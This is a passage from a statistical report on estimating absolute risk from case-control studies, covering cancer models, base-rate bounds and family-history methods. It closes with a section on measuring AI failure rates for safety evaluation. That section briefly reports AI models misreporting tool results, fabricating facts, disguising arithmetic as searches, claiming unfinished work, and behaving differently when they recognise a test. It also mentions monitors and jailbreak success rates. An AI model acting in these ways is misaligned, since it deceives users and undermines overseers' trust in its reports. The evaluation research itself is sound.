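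Tests for such combinations often have little power. Blechter and colleagues found no significant interaction between their score and family history (p = 0.45) and suggest that the two contribute independently, but only 86 of the 1,500 women in that analysis had an affected relative. Among those 86, the risk between ages 30 and 80 was 3.4 times as high in the top score group as in the bottom one, compared with 8.6 times among all the women. The two ratios would be similar if the effects of the score and family history simply multiplied, although the bottom 5% of 86 women is only about four people.

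The density study's results for low-risk women could also mean that multiplying the factors' effects exaggerates their combined effect. A woman with several favourable factors gets a very low prediction because the model multiplies several numbers below 1. Errors in measuring density could produce the same pattern.

### Counting the same risk twice

Even if the effects multiply, each relative risk has to be adjusted for the other factors in the model. Family history and a polygenic score overlap because relatives share genes. If the score's odds ratio is 1.6 per standard deviation, women with breast cancer have scores 0.47 standard deviations above average. Their daughters inherit half of that excess on average, or 0.235 standard deviations, which multiplies the daughters' rate of breast cancer by 1.6^0.235, or 1.12.

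If a study without genetic data finds that an affected mother doubles the rate, that doubling already includes the factor of 1.12. A model that also contains the score should use 2/1.12, or 1.79, for family history. iCARE can make this correction automatically by subtracting half the variance of the score from the logarithm of the family history effect:

adjusted β = β − 0.5 × Σ βᵢ² × 2fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

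where fᵢ is the frequency of variant i. In the example, the variance is 0.47², or 0.22, and half of it is 0.11, the logarithm of 1.12. Users should leave the option off if the original study already adjusted for the score, or they will subtract the shared part twice.

Suppose 15% of women have an affected relative and a researcher omits the correction. Dividing by the average relative risk keeps the predicted total number of cancers correct, but predictions are about 8% too high for women with a family history and 3% too low for other women. The error will grow as scores improve. One of Blechter and colleagues' current lung cancer scores accounts for a factor of 1.11 of the 1.84-fold risk among people with an affected sibling. They project that a study with 55,000 cases and 550,000 controls would raise this factor to about 1.31.

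Factors that tend not to occur together cause the opposite problem. Heavier women usually have less dense breasts, but after menopause both weight and density raise the risk of breast cancer. Darabi and colleagues point out that studies therefore underestimate the effect of density if they ignore body size. The 2025 density study adjusted its relative risks for weight in women over 50, but only for age in younger women. The direction of the error from omitting weight is less certain in younger women, because weight has a different relationship with breast cancer before menopause.

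As an example for older women, suppose half of them are heavy, and that 20% of heavy women and 60% of light women have dense breasts. Density doubles the rate, and being heavy multiplies it by 1.67. A study that measured only density would find a relative risk of 1.61, and one that measured only weight would find 1.25. A model that multiplied these two figures would give:

| Group | Share of women | True rate relative to average | Predicted rate relative to average |
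|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, dense breasts | 10% | 1.85 | 1.46 |
| Light, dense breasts | 30% | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Heavy, breasts not dense | 40% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Light, breasts not dense | 20% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The predicted total is correct, so the overall E/O would be 1. Checking one factor at a time would show fairly small errors, with an E/O of 0.95 among all women with dense breasts and 0.91 among all heavy women. The errors are much larger for combinations of the two factors, where the E/O is 0.79 for heavy women with dense breasts and 1.30 for light women without dense breasts.

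## When the population rate is unknown: ranges, family histories and outside averages

The cancer models described so far take their incidence rates from registries, but many outcomes have no registry, or only one that covers a different kind of population. *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* points out that reliable rates may be especially hard to find, or to apply to another population, for the uncommon outcomes that case-control studies often examine.

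Investigators who don't know the population rate may still know a range it must lie in, may have asked participants about their relatives, or may know how common the risk factors are in the population.

### A range instead of a rate

King and Zeng ask investigators for the lowest and highest base rates they consider possible, and put each into Bayes' rule. The risks of exposed and unexposed people both rise steadily with the base rate, so these two rates give the lowest and highest possible risks. The relative risk also moves in one direction, from the odds ratio towards 1, as the disease becomes more common.

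Their first example, from the economist Charles Manski, is about smoking and heart disease. Smokers make up 60% of people with heart disease and 49% of people without it.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 15% | Base rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers' risk | 6% | 18% | 0% to 100% |
| Non-smokers' risk | 4% | 12% | 0% to 100% |
| Relative risk | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1 to 1.56 |
| Difference in risk (percentage points) | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0 to 11 |

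An investigator who knows only that the base rate is between 5% and 15% can say that a smoker's risk is between 6% and 18%. The threefold range in the base rate produces an almost equally wide range in each person's risk but hardly changes the relative risk.

The difference in risk needs more care because it doesn't always move in one direction. It is zero if nobody gets the disease and zero again if everybody does, so it must rise and then fall in between. To find the peak, let o be the odds of disease for unexposed people and OR the odds ratio. The difference is

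OR × o/(1 + OR × o) − o/(1 + o)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

OR/(1 + OR × o)² = 1/(1 + o)²

Taking square roots and rearranging leaves o = 1/√OR. At the peak, unexposed people therefore have odds of 1/√OR and exposed people have odds of √OR. Converting both to risks and subtracting gives

largest difference = (√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1)

King and Zeng reach this result by simplifying a much longer formula by Manski. The simplified version requires only the odds ratio, which a case-control study provides.

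In the example from the beginning of the report, 60% of cases and 20% of controls had the exposure, and the odds ratio was 6. The risk difference is largest at a base rate of 45%, where the risks are 71% and 29% and the difference is 42 percentage points. If an investigator knows that the base rate is between 30% and 60%, the difference is between 38.6 and 42.0 points. Calculating it only at the two endpoints would give 38.6 and 39.0, a range that is too narrow because it misses the peak. For most cancers the base rate is far below the peak, so the two endpoints are enough.

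King and Zeng also reanalysed a real study, in which 350 people with HIV had had bacterial pneumonia and 700 had not. Its investigators believed from earlier research that between 9.7% and 29% of people with HIV have an episode of the disease. King and Zeng treated this range as 99% certain and spread the remaining 1% over other values up to 60%. Their intervals, which have at least 95% confidence, allow for sampling error as well:

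| Risk factor | Odds ratio | Relative risk | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.81–3.64 | 1.52–3.13 | 5–26% | 13–47% | 5–27 |
| Injecting drugs | 1.44–2.70 | 1.31–2.45 | 5–26% | 10–38% | 3–19 |
| Previous pneumonia | 1.01–1.88 | 1.01–1.73 | 8–31% | 9–40% | 0–13 |
| Cirrhosis | 1.01–2.49 | 1.03–2.17 | 8–31% | 10–50% | 0–20 |

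The ranges of possible risk for smokers and non-smokers overlap, yet the difference between the two risks is clearly above zero. This is possible because the same base rate applies to both groups. If the base rate is low enough for smokers to have a 13% risk, non-smokers can't have a 26% risk.

A range of 13% to 47% is wide, but it is still more useful to a patient than an odds ratio. A larger study would not narrow it much. The odds at the upper limit are about 5.9 times the odds at the lower limit. Uncertainty about the base rate accounts for a factor of 3.8, which would remain even if the investigators recruited everyone with HIV who had ever had pneumonia.

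An investigator could instead assign a probability to each possible base rate and calculate an average risk. King and Zeng support this when the probabilities rest on good information, but warn that the data can't be used to correct them if they are wrong. A larger sample reduces the effect of a poor initial guess in most statistical problems, but not in this one. A deliberately vague guess doesn't help either, because spreading the probability evenly from 0% to 100% implies an average base rate of 50%, which would be absurd for most diseases.

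The same approach works when investigators draw controls from everyone at risk each time a case occurs. The unknown quantity is then the sampling fraction at each case, so a study may have hundreds of them. A person's risk rises with every one of these fractions, and setting them all to their lowest or highest plausible values gives its bounds. If the rate ratio is constant over time, the difference in risk depends on the fractions only through the cumulative baseline hazard Q:

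difference = e^(−r₀Q) − e^(−r₁Q)

where r₀ and r₁ are the two groups' relative risks. This also has a peak. With a rate ratio of 6, it is 58 percentage points, when 88% of exposed people and 30% of unexposed people fall ill.

*Causal Inference under Outcome-Based Sampling with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2020) extends the idea to the extra risk an exposure causes when the investigator knows only an upper limit on the base rate. Its bounds run from zero to the largest value that any base rate up to the limit would produce. That value may occur at a base rate below the limit, so checking the limit alone is not enough, as with King and Zeng's difference.

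### What relatives reveal about incidence

Case-control investigators often ask participants which of their relatives have had the disease, and at what age. They usually treat the answers as a risk factor, as Gail's team did, but the answers also contain information about incidence. Because the investigators selected participants, but not their relatives, by whether they had the disease, the number of affected relatives depends partly on how common the disease is in the population.

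The relatives are not a random sample, because many diseases run in families. Suppose that 19% of cases' relatives and 9% of controls' relatives get a disease, ignoring age for the moment. In a study with equal numbers of each, 14% of all the relatives have had it. This is too high for the population, where far fewer than half of people are related to a case in this way. If τ is the base rate, the population's average is

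0.19τ + 0.09(1 − τ)

If relatives have the same risk as everyone else, this average must equal τ, so τ = 0.09/(1 − 0.19 + 0.09), or 10%.

A usable method has to account for age. *On Estimation of the Hazard Function from Population-based Case-Control Studies* (2018) uses family histories to estimate the baseline hazard at each age, which can then be combined with any logistic regression fitted to the same cases and controls. It uses a copula, a formula for how closely two relatives' ages at onset are associated. Zucker and Gorfine (2018) avoid choosing such a formula in *An improved fully nonparametric estimator of the marginal survival function*.

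Their method relies on comparing the relatives of people of slightly different ages. Consider men who are free of prostate cancer at 60. Over the next year a few of them develop it and the rest reach 61 without it. The relatives of the men who were healthy at 60 are therefore a mixture of these two groups' relatives. Suppose the interviews give the following figures:

| Participants | Relatives who reach 70 without the disease |
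|---|---|
| Free of the disease at 60 | 92.0% |
| Developed it at 60 | 82.1% |
| Free of the disease at 61 | 92.1% |

The share of men who developed the disease during the year is (92.1 − 92.0)/(92.1 − 82.1), or 1%. That is the incidence rate at 60, and the calculation did not use the number of cases or controls. Zucker and Gorfine write the same relationship in continuous time as

λ(t) × [S₀(u|t) − S₁(u|t)] = ∂S₀(u|t)/∂t

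Here λ(t) is the incidence rate at age t. S₀(u|t) is the share of relatives still free of the disease at age u if the participant was free of it at t, and S₁(u|t) is the share if the participant developed it at t. The method combines the results for all ages u, giving more weight to the ages at which the two groups of relatives differ most.

If a disease doesn't run in families at all, both sides of the equation are zero and the method gives no answer. Even when the disease does run in families, the method depends on small differences among the controls' relatives. In the example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the figure for men healthy at 60 could double the estimated rate or reduce it to zero.

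Zucker and Gorfine also assume that all of a participant's relatives resemble him to the same degree, although he shares half of his genes with his father and about a quarter with an uncle. They further assume that relatives and participants have the same risk at each age. The equation gives the participants' own rate even without this second assumption, but a safeguard in the method depends on it. The population's risk should lie between the risks of controls' relatives and cases' relatives, so Zucker and Gorfine replace any estimate outside these limits with the nearer limit.

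The method did well in simulations in which 15% or 60% of people eventually got the disease. Zucker and Gorfine then applied it to 730 men from the Seattle area who had developed prostate cancer between 40 and 64, and 693 controls. The participants reported on 7,316 fathers, brothers and uncles. Prostate cancer had occurred in 5.6% of the cases' relatives and 2.9% of the controls'. The registry that supplied the cases belongs to SEER, so there was a figure to compare the estimates with:

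| Source | Risk of prostate cancer by age 64 | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zucker and Gorfine's method | 1.1% | 0.9 |
| An earlier version of the method | 5.8% | 5.8 |
| All relatives pooled, with no correction | 1.9% | 0.2 |
| SEER registries | 5.0% | |

The new estimate is about a fifth of the registry figure, and more than four standard errors away from it. The earlier version came closer, but its standard error is so large that this may be luck. (The published estimates also have the share of men free of prostate cancer rising from 99.10% at 58 to 99.34% at 60, which is impossible.)

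The family histories probably understate the incidence in the registry. About half of the relatives came from cases' families, so the pooled risk should have been higher than SEER's, but it was less than half of SEER's. Some men may not know that an uncle had prostate cancer, and many fathers and uncles reached their sixties before a blood test began to find large numbers of early cancers. The safeguard then made it impossible to get the right answer, because it does not allow an estimate higher than the risk among cases' relatives. That risk can't be much above 3.7%, since the two groups of relatives are about the same size and their pooled risk is 1.9%.

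In the simple example, the estimated base rate would fall from 10% to 4.7% if all participants forgot half of their affected relatives, to 5.3% if only the controls did, and to 9.0% if only the cases did. The method therefore depends mainly on what healthy people know about their relatives' illnesses, and they have less reason than patients to have asked about them.

### The base rate from an outside average

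Data on risk factors are often much easier to find than data on disease. A health survey may record how many people smoke without recording who later gets lung cancer, and a company may keep its AI system's ordinary conversations without checking them for failures. *Efficient semi-supervised inference for logistic regression under case-control studies* (2024) shows that combining such a sample with case-control data is enough to find the logistic model's intercept, and with it the base rate. This method requires each person's data. The method in *Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) requires only the averages, which are often published when the individual records are not.

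The population consists of people who get the disease and people who don't, so its average for any risk factor is a mixture of the averages in those two groups. Let μ₁ be the average among cases, μ₀ the average among controls and μ the average in the population. Then

τμ₁ + (1 − τ)μ₀ = μ

and therefore

τ = (μ − μ₀)/(μ₁ − μ₀)

If 70% of cases, 30% of controls and 40% of the population have the exposure, the base rate is (40 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 25%. The population's percentage is a quarter of the way from the controls' to the cases', so a quarter of the population must be cases. The formula fails if cases and controls have the same average, since the population's average would then be the same at any base rate.

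Shi and colleagues build this equation into the fitting of the logistic model. They give each participant a weight and find the weights and coefficients that best fit the study while reproducing the outside averages. If the outside averages come from a sample, the fitted averages may differ from them, but the model is penalized for the difference, more heavily when the outside sample is larger. Using more risk factors can't make the estimates less precise in large samples.

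They tested the method on 752 people from a well-known dataset on diabetes among the Pima, a Native American people. They randomly split the data in half, drew 100 people with diabetes and 100 without from one half, and took the average glucose level, body mass index and number of pregnancies from the other. Over 100 repetitions, the estimated share with diabetes averaged 35.4%, compared with 35.1% in the full dataset.

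This is a good result on average, but a single study of this size would be much less reliable. The intercept had an average standard error of 0.34, so for someone with average values of all three risk factors, the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 48%. That interval may be too wide, because the method often overstated the intercept's standard error in the simulations, sometimes by a factor of two or more.

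The simulations also used favourable conditions. The base rates were 6.7% and 11.6%, and the strongest risk factors multiplied or divided the odds of disease by 7.4 per standard deviation. The polygenic score for breast cancer in the previous section, one of the strongest predictors of that disease, multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

### Why outside averages fail for rare outcomes

Suppose that 70% of cases and 30% of controls still have the exposure but the base rate is 0.1%. The population figure is then 30.04%. To distinguish this from 30%, an investigator would want a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, and a survey would need

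0.3004 × 0.6996/0.0001² ≈ 21 million people

Even this gives a standard error of 0.025 percentage points for the base rate, a quarter of the rate itself. The table shows how many people it takes to get the same relative precision at other base rates, and how many it would take to follow people and count those who get the disease instead.

| Base rate | Exposed share of population | People needed to measure the exposure | People needed to count the disease |
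|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 380 | 48 |
| 10% | 34% | 2,200 | 140 |
| 1% | 30.4% | 210,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 30.04% | 21 million | 16,000 |
| 0.01% | 30.004% | 2.1 billion | 160,000 |

Each time the base rate falls tenfold, the survey must be about a hundred times as large, while the direct count needs only ten times as many people. The outside average is therefore worth using only if someone has already collected it, or if counting the outcome costs far more than recording the exposure.

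The table is also too optimistic because it treats the 30% among controls as exact. With 1,000 controls, that figure has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. At a base rate of 0.1%, the case-control study would need millions of controls, even if a census had recorded everyone's exposure.

The method also assumes that cases and controls in the study have the same averages as cases and non-cases in the outside population. Suppose exposed people were slightly more willing to take part, so that 31% of controls had the exposure instead of 30%. If the true base rate is 25%, the formula gives (40 − 31)/(70 − 31), or 23%, which is a tolerable error, but if the true base rate is 0.1%, it gives −2.5%, which is impossible.

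The outside source can cause the same problem. If a survey worded its question differently and found that 31% of the population had the exposure instead of 30.04%, the estimated base rate would be 2.5%, which is 25 times the true rate. In the diabetes test, Shi and colleagues avoided such problems by splitting one dataset at random, so both halves had the same kinds of people and the same measurements. Both may differ when an investigator combines a hospital study with a national survey.

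Outside averages for several risk factors provide a partial check, because each gives its own estimate of the base rate. If the smoking average implies a base rate of 20% and the body weight average implies 5%, and sampling error can't explain the gap, at least one of the averages does not fit the study. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence, because the volunteers may differ from the population in both smoking and body weight.

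When the population rate of a rare outcome is unknown, investigators can usually still give a range for it. King and Zeng recommend basing the range on registry or survey data from the target population if possible, and otherwise on data from a closely related population. Investigators can then estimate absolute risk without measuring the population's rate directly, but they still need some information about the population beyond the cases and controls they recruited.

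## AI failures: prompts chosen for causing failure, and failure rates in real use

AI developers have a similar problem to epidemiologists who study a rare disease. Most of a chatbot's replies are harmless, so researchers who read a random sample would find few failures. Instead, they often build enriched datasets, in which failures, or the inputs that provoke them, are far more common than in real use. Researchers can use these datasets to learn how a system fails, but not to measure a failure's production rate, the share of real conversations or tasks in which it occurs.

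Researchers enrich datasets with AI failures in two ways. Some select transcripts by outcome and compare conversations that went wrong with ordinary ones. Others select inputs by writing or collecting prompts (the messages users send) that are likely to make the system fail.

### Selecting conversations by outcome

Selecting transcripts by outcome is a case-control design. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 replies in which a chatbot misreported the output of one of its tools, such as a web search, and 1,000 in which it did not. The tool had produced an error just before 600 of the failures and 200 of the other replies.

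These are the same counts as in the example at the start of the report, so the odds ratio is again 6, and the uncorrected model would give a misleading 75% chance of misreporting after a tool error. Correcting the intercept lowers that chance to 0.6% if the production rate is 1 in 500, and to 0.006% if it is 1 in 50,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, contains a real example. One test uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. These are cases without controls, so OpenAI would also need a sample of ordinary conversations to calculate an odds ratio, and it would need to know what share of all errors users flag to calculate a rate. That share probably varies by subject, because people notice mistakes about their own job more easily than mistakes about medieval history, and this variation would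 bias even the odds ratio.

OpenAI has the new model answer the questions from these conversations and measures how often its answers contain errors. The old models failed on these questions, which makes them difficult inputs for the new model but not known failures. OpenAI expects the resulting error rates to be much higher than those in production.

### Selecting prompts that provoke failure

OpenAI tested the safeguards on its GPT-Image-2.5 models with prompts designed to produce images that would break its rules on violence, sexual content and other subjects. It notes that the results do not show how often people send such prompts.

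This kind of test resembles a cohort study that enrols only smokers. It measures the failure rate on the inputs it includes, without any need for controls, but not how common those inputs are. The production rate depends on both:

production rate = Σ (share of real inputs of type j) × (failure rate on type j)

Suppose a system fails on 20% of the prompts in a test. If one in 1,000 prompts in real use is like the test prompts, such prompts cause 20 failures per 100,000 replies. If only one in 100,000 is like them, they cause 0.2 failures per 100,000 replies. Neither figure includes failures on other prompts.

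OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for harassment. The model gave unsafe replies to 17.8% of a set of difficult prompts, but OpenAI estimated that only 0.056% of its replies in ordinary use would break the harassment policy, about one three-hundredth as many. (The lower figure is a forecast from before the release, and it ignores safeguards outside the model.)

### Turning test scores into production rates

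In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI could predict how often a model would misbehave in real use before releasing it. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content or conduct towards users, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Another AI model graded the last reply in each conversation.

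One of the tested methods uses Challenging Prompts, a set that OpenAI already used for its safety reports. The prompts come from real conversations, but OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The rates also rank violence and sexual content in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In production, however, the graders found disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence (110.2 and 13.7 per 100,000 replies).

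To turn the scores into rates, Williams and colleagues compared the scores of the three previous models with those models' production rates. For each category they fitted a line:

log(production rate) = a × log(score) + b

They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation. The figures for sexual content show how this can go wrong:

| Model | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Production rate per 100,000 replies |
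|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 53.9 predicted, 110.2 observed |

Among the first three models, those with worse test scores had lower production rates, so the fitted line slopes downwards. GPT-5.4 scored worse than GPT-5.2, so the line predicted a large fall in the production rate, but the rate rose. A line with two coefficients fitted to three points can easily make this kind of error.

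The line also predicted poorly from scores of zero. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line predicted a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier models had also scored zero, so the prediction of 0.1 per 100,000 depended entirely on a small adjustment that keeps the logarithms finite. The observed rate was 4.6.

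Like the cancer registry rates in the Gail model, the earlier production rates supply a level of risk that the enriched data lack. But a registry rate describes a population directly, whereas the fitted line has to predict the rate for a model that nobody has used yet. A closer equivalent of Gail's method would multiply the previous model's production rate by the ratio of the two models' test scores. For harassment this gives 56.0 × 21.0/19.0, or 62 per 100,000, close to the observed 63.4. For sexual content involving minors it gives 27, more than twice the observed 12.3. The calculation is right only if the failure rate changes between models by the same factor on challenging prompts as on ordinary ones.

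### Replaying real conversations with the new model

In their main method, Williams and colleagues take a uniform random sample of user messages from conversations with the previous model, without enrichment. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply. Because every eligible message has the same chance of selection, the share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast, with no correction for sampling.

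The method also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of replayed ones. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a conventional test may give the wrong failure rate even for the inputs it contains.

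The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. The team revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before any member had looked at the production results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

They first compared how often each method predicted correctly whether a category of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The comparison covers the nine categories that have challenging prompts, over three model releases:

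| | Replayed conversations | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 20 of 27 correct | 16 of 27 correct |
| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

Replaying conversations predicted more of the changes correctly than Challenging Prompts did, but there were only 13 changes. Three of the six errors for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, replayed conversations would have predicted 9 of 10 changes correctly, and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10. Across all 20 categories, replayed conversations predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

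Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Observed | Replayed conversations | GPT-5.2's rate | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
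| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Misreporting tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | |
| Fabricating facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | |
| Using search as a calculator | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | |

The replayed conversations gave better estimates than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories. The difference in average score was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results, so they do not treat it as confirming their hypothesis. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error across all the forecasts as a factor of 1.5.

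But a developer could have done about as well by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Judged by how probable each forecast made the observed number of failures, replaying conversations beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but did slightly worse on average. Replaying did much better for misreported tool results and much worse for fabricated facts, and these differences almost cancelled. Most of the remaining disadvantage came from one category, using search as a calculator.

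Replaying conversations predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful when rates change this much, but the comparison is biased in favour of replaying because the previous rate is, by definition, wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in these categories. A developer also cannot know in advance which categories will change this much.

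### The worst forecast

OpenAI calls it "calculator hacking" when a model does arithmetic with its web browsing tool but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 3.

The error could have come from the conversations, since people may use a new model differently, or from the simulation. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own users. Any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulation, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. The team had generated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, and tools such as web search do not return the same results twice. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error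 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools matter even more when a model works as an agent, because it may read files, run programs and change things outside the conversation. OpenAI uses another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. It tested this on its employees' coding tasks by having a judge try to pick out the real transcript. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code and other records, the judge chose the simulated transcript 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the judge chose it 11.6% of the time.

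The company has since used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). However, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The gap between the models was about the same in tasks where neither mentioned this possibility, but the simulation may still partly explain Astra's low absolute rate.

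### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to older models. For its GPT-4.5 safety report, OpenAI had instead selected the 200 WildChat conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on an automatic filter for harmful content. That selection could test how the model responds to such messages, but a random sample can also indicate how often the model misbehaves.

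Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such predictions are useful for an auditor with no other data, but would be a weak basis for choosing between two models.

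*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, because the rates varied by a factor of about 10,000.

The predictions were much worse for six categories involving tools and longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably dominate that figure, because Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of a factor of 3.6 across all the dishonesty categories. The weakness is understandable, since about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Using them to forecast how agents behave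 is like applying one country's cancer rates to another country with different habits.

### Grader errors at low rates

All these rates depend on an AI grader, because nobody can read a million conversations. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of its mistakes:

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true failure rate, t is the share of failures that the grader flags, and f is the share of acceptable replies that it flags (its false-positive rate).

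Suppose the grader catches every failure and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable replies. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a million replies contain 100 failures. The grader flags those 100 and about 1,000 acceptable replies, so the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate.

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Measured/true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.08% | 1.004 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 1.1 |
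| 0.1% | 0.20% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 101 |

This grader would look almost perfect on a set of difficult prompts with a 20% failure rate. Developers who check a grader only on data enriched for failures can therefore miss an error that would make its estimates badly wrong in production.

In principle, the formula can be reversed to recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f)/(t − f)

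This requires knowing f very precisely. In the example with a true rate of 0.01%, the measured rate is 0.11%. If f were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of zero. To estimate f with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, people would have to check about 10 million acceptable replies. They could instead read the 1,100 flagged replies in each million and discard the false alarms. This takes far less work, but it does not find the failures that the grader missed.

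The low rates that Williams and colleagues observed limit how often their graders can have flagged replies wrongly. The grader for self-harm flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. But the rate doesn't show how many of those flags were correct. Accurate forecasts don't show this either, because the team used the same graders before and after release, and a consistent error would affect both the forecast and the observed rate.

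For the rarest failures, every flag can be a false alarm. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI reports that the monitor has assigned this level only in false positives and in artificial tests of the monitor.

Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Something similar happened in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, which appeared to produce more hateful content than GPT-5.4 on the challenging prompts. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score, and that translating it does not break the company's rules.

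### What attack success rates can establish

Red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is usually the share of goals the attacker achieves, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, rather than the share of attacks that work, and that it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 392 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

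In one published comparison, a new method for getting round a model's safeguards succeeded on 89% of goals with 392 attempts at each, while an older method succeeded on 31% with one attempt at each. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a model the original harmful requests 50 times each, using no special technique and a setting that makes its replies more varied, and succeeded on 83% of the goals. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier evaluation had succeeded on 88% with the same model, according to a slightly different grader.

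They conclude that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. A well-defined rate is the probability that an attacker with specified goals, methods and number of attempts will succeed. To convert it into a failure rate in real use, a developer would also need to know how many such attackers use the system and how often they try.

A test with no failures has a similar limitation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model passes all 520 prompts in a widely used test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the test 59% of the time. The upper limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model could fail mostly on a kind of prompt that the test rarely includes but users send constantly. A perfect result therefore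 sets no limit on the failure rate in production without some assumption connecting that rate to the failure rate on the test.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that such tests are nearly worthless. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's failure rate on the test prompts is a suspected value or half that value. With 520 prompts, seeing no failures is stronger evidence than seeing one if the suspected rate is above about 1 in 750. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence, because a test with no failures is likely at either rate.

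Many stress tests do not aim to measure a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof" that a system is capable of some harmful behaviour. A developer can then fix the problem without knowing how common it is. For rare and severe failures, there may be no good alternative to stress tests, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and describes them as a complement to stress tests. Researchers can measure lower rates by oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results.

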